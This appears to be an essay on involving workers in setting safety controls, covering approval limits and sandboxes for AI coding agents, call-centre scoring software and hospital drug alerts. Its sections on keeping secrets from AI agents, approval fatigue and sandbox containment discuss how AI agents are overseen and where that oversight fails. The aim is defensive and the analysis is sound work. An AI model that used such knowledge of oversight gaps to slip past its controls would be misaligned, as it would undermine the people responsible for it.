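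Even full disclosure may not stop people from approving actions that nobody requested. In Yan's experiment, everyone saw a plain description of each action, including the data, recipient or amount of money involved, and many still approved unrequested ones.

### Illustration: a strict rule and a milder one

Suppose a strict limit on what staff may let an AI agent do would prevent 90 per cent of harm if everyone followed it, but staff follow it only 60 per cent of the time. If the protection falls in proportion to compliance, the limit prevents 54 per cent of the harm (0.90 × 0.60). Staff then negotiate a milder limit, which would prevent 75 per cent of harm if always followed, and they follow it 85 per cent of the time. The milder limit prevents about 64 per cent (0.75 × 0.85), and it does better than the strict one as long as compliance with it stays above 72 per cent.

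These figures are invented, and the research gives little reason to expect participation alone to raise compliance by 25 percentage points. Much of the rise could occur because the milder rule is easier to follow. An employer could relax a rule without consulting anyone, but staff are more likely than the employer to know which part to relax.

The multiplication is also valid only if people break the rule as often in dangerous situations as in safe ones. If they break the strict limit mainly when little can go wrong, it gives more than 54 per cent protection, and negotiating a looser limit could be a mistake. An employer would need to know when people break the rule as well as how often.

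### Illustration: when one lapse is enough

Some containment rules fail completely if one person breaks them. Suppose 100 people must each keep a password away from an AI agent, and each has a 99 per cent chance of complying. If their lapses are independent, the chance that all 100 comply is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. If each person's chance of complying is 99.9 per cent, the chance that all 100 comply is about 90 per cent.

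An improvement that a safety manager would welcome can therefore make almost no difference here. If participation raised average compliance from 95 to 97 per cent, the chance of at least one lapse would fall only from 99.4 to 95.2 per cent. Going from 99 to 99.9 per cent would matter a great deal, but people would have to eliminate nine out of ten lapses and sustain that improvement. If all 100 people faced the same choice every day at 99.9 per cent compliance, the chance of five days without a lapse would be only 61 per cent.

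Treating lapses as independent is a simplification. If an urgent fault tempts everyone to break the rule on the same day, lapses cluster, and the same average rate leaves more days on which nobody lapses. But lapses would have to cluster heavily before it was safe to rely on everyone's good behaviour.

For this reason, engineers often build such controls so that they do not depend on compliance. A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach, so an AI agent inside it can't open the customer database even if a tired developer approves the request. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), Anthropic reports that letting Claude Code act without asking inside a sandbox cut approval requests by 84 per cent. People then have more attention for the requests that remain. Safety also depends less on the 100 users and more on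 the few people who configure the sandbox. Anthropic's misconfigured tests in 2026 show that even a specialist company can make mistakes in doing so.

### Does opacity make workers' knowledge less useful?

One view is that AI leaves workers with little to contribute, so specialists with good test data should choose the controls. Unlike a presser, who could see why a new method was slow, a call-centre agent cannot see why a model marked her down. Some faults also show up only across many cases. Facchini's audits used 248,400 requests to AI models, and no employee could have detected a shift in bias from the few decisions she saw.

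The opposing view is that reports from the people who see a model's mistakes become more valuable if nobody can fully predict what it will do. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) describes how developers noticed in March 2023 that GPT-4 was following instructions differently, although OpenAI had announced no update. Their forum posts revealed the change about a week after it began, and no automatic monitoring had raised an alarm. This is a brief second-hand account, but staff have caught faults in other systems too. In *Customer Service Representative's Perception of the AI Assistant* (2025), call-centre staff said that the assistant classified customers' attitudes by how loudly they spoke. Most staff ignored its emotion labels, which protected their own work but did not correct the software.

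The opacity of AI models is a convincing reason not to ask staff to choose a model or predict its rare failures, but a much weaker reason to deny them a say in how they report failures and what happens next. Liu, McCoy and colleagues (2024), in *Why do users override alerts?*, used a language model to summarise the comments that hospital staff left when they overrode an alert, so that the hospital could improve its alerts. Staff can comment only on the faults they notice, so employers would still need to test systematically for bias and for errors that look plausible.

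### Three deployments compared

The table gives a judgement of how far each condition typically holds in three deployments. A particular employer may be better or worse placed.

| Condition | Call scoring | Hospital alerts | Access limits on AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers understand the hazard | They know the calls, not the model | They know the patients and much of the medicine | They know the code, not everything the AI agent does |
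| They bear the risk | Yes for pay, no for bad advice to customers | Mostly patients do | Mostly the firm and its customers do |
| The control stays as agreed | Not if the vendor updates the model | Yes for fixed rules, less so for AI predictions | The limits can, though the AI agent may change |
| The employer can change it | The use of scores, but often not the model | Often, alert by alert | Usually |
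| Compliance is visible | The words are, but not whether the agent listened | Overrides are, but not the reasons | Approvals are, but not attention |
| Jobs are not at stake | Often they are | Usually holds | Uncertain |
| Details can be disclosed | Partly | Mostly | Partly, because of attackers |

### What call-centre agents could decide

Call-centre agents could usefully help decide what consequences the software's scores may have, how agents can challenge a score, and which calls managers should use to test the software. These choices draw on the agents' knowledge, and the employer can honour them whatever the vendor does. For example, agents and their managers could pick 200 old calls and agree on a fair score for each. The firm could then rescore those calls after every software update, and stop using the scores for pay if too many had changed.

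Contact center agents are less able to judge whether the software treats different groups equally. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (2026) uses counterfactual tests, which change a detail that should not affect the score and check whether the score changes. Worker representatives could ask for these tests and see the results without running them themselves.

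We still need a study that compares call-centre agents who help set these terms with agents in similar centres where managers set them. It would have to measure whether customers got the right help, as well as how the software scored the calls. The German survey of monitoring did not measure whether workers had a say over a particular system.

### What clinicians could decide about alerts

Hospital software warns clinicians about dangers such as harmful drug interactions. Most of these systems use fixed rules, though some now use AI. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* cites research in which clinicians overrode between 49 and 96 per cent of drug-interaction alerts. It also describes a hospital where clinicians received an average of 48 alerts per admission, 92 per cent of them clinically insignificant. The hospital withdrew the system and redesigned it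 with 75 per cent fewer alerts.

Clinicians are well placed to say which alerts are useless. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes one that appeared when a doctor opened a patient's medication list before the pharmacist had finished checking it, a problem anyone who used the list could have explained. Ignoring a faulty alert may be the right thing to do, so overrides are a poor measure of non-compliance.

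The best evidence on removing alerts comes from a hospital that surveyed its doctors. In *Physicians’ Perspectives on Prescription Alerts*, 81 per cent said the number of alerts overwhelmed them, and 55 per cent said they dismissed alerts unread. Partly because of these answers, the researchers removed two types of alert, about 13,000 alerts a month, and found no significant change in prescribing. This suggests that the removed alerts had little effect on what doctors prescribed. It does not show that patients were equally safe, or that doctors paid more attention to the remaining alerts, which is the main reason for removing any.

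It could help to let clinicians decide which routine alerts to drop and when the rest should appear. They should have less freedom to drop warnings about rare but deadly drug combinations, because many clinicians will never have seen one and patients bear the risk. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* notes that the proposed remedies for alert fatigue have shown promise only in single-site studies. A stronger study would cover many hospitals, with clinicians choosing the alerts in some and specialists in others, and compare the number of patient injuries.

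### What a software team could decide about its AI agents

A software team should probably not vote on whether an AI agent may read passwords or customer data, because one bad decision could expose everyone. The firm can block that access technically and explain why. Developers can usefully decide which routine actions the agent may take inside a sandbox, what an approval request must show, and how quickly someone must answer an exception request.

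Developers' preferences may conflict with security less than security teams expect. When Wu and colleagues asked what would make developers give AI agents more autonomy, more than half of the responses described agents with firm limits, visible actions or effects that people could undo. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82 per cent of respondents were more willing to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment. These are stated preferences, but they suggest many developers would welcome a good sandbox.

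Developers who compared the code before and after a change were also less likely to approve four sensitive types of action without close review. They may be more careful in general, or seeing exactly what will change may make a request easier to judge. If the second explanation is right, the team could usefully work on how requests are designed.

No experiment has yet combined these elements in a working team. A firm could let some teams choose the details of their limits with the security staff and assign equally strict limits to other teams, giving both groups the same explanation. It could then send every team harmless test requests that they ought to refuse. It would have to count refusals and check whether developers had moved their work to an unapproved tool.
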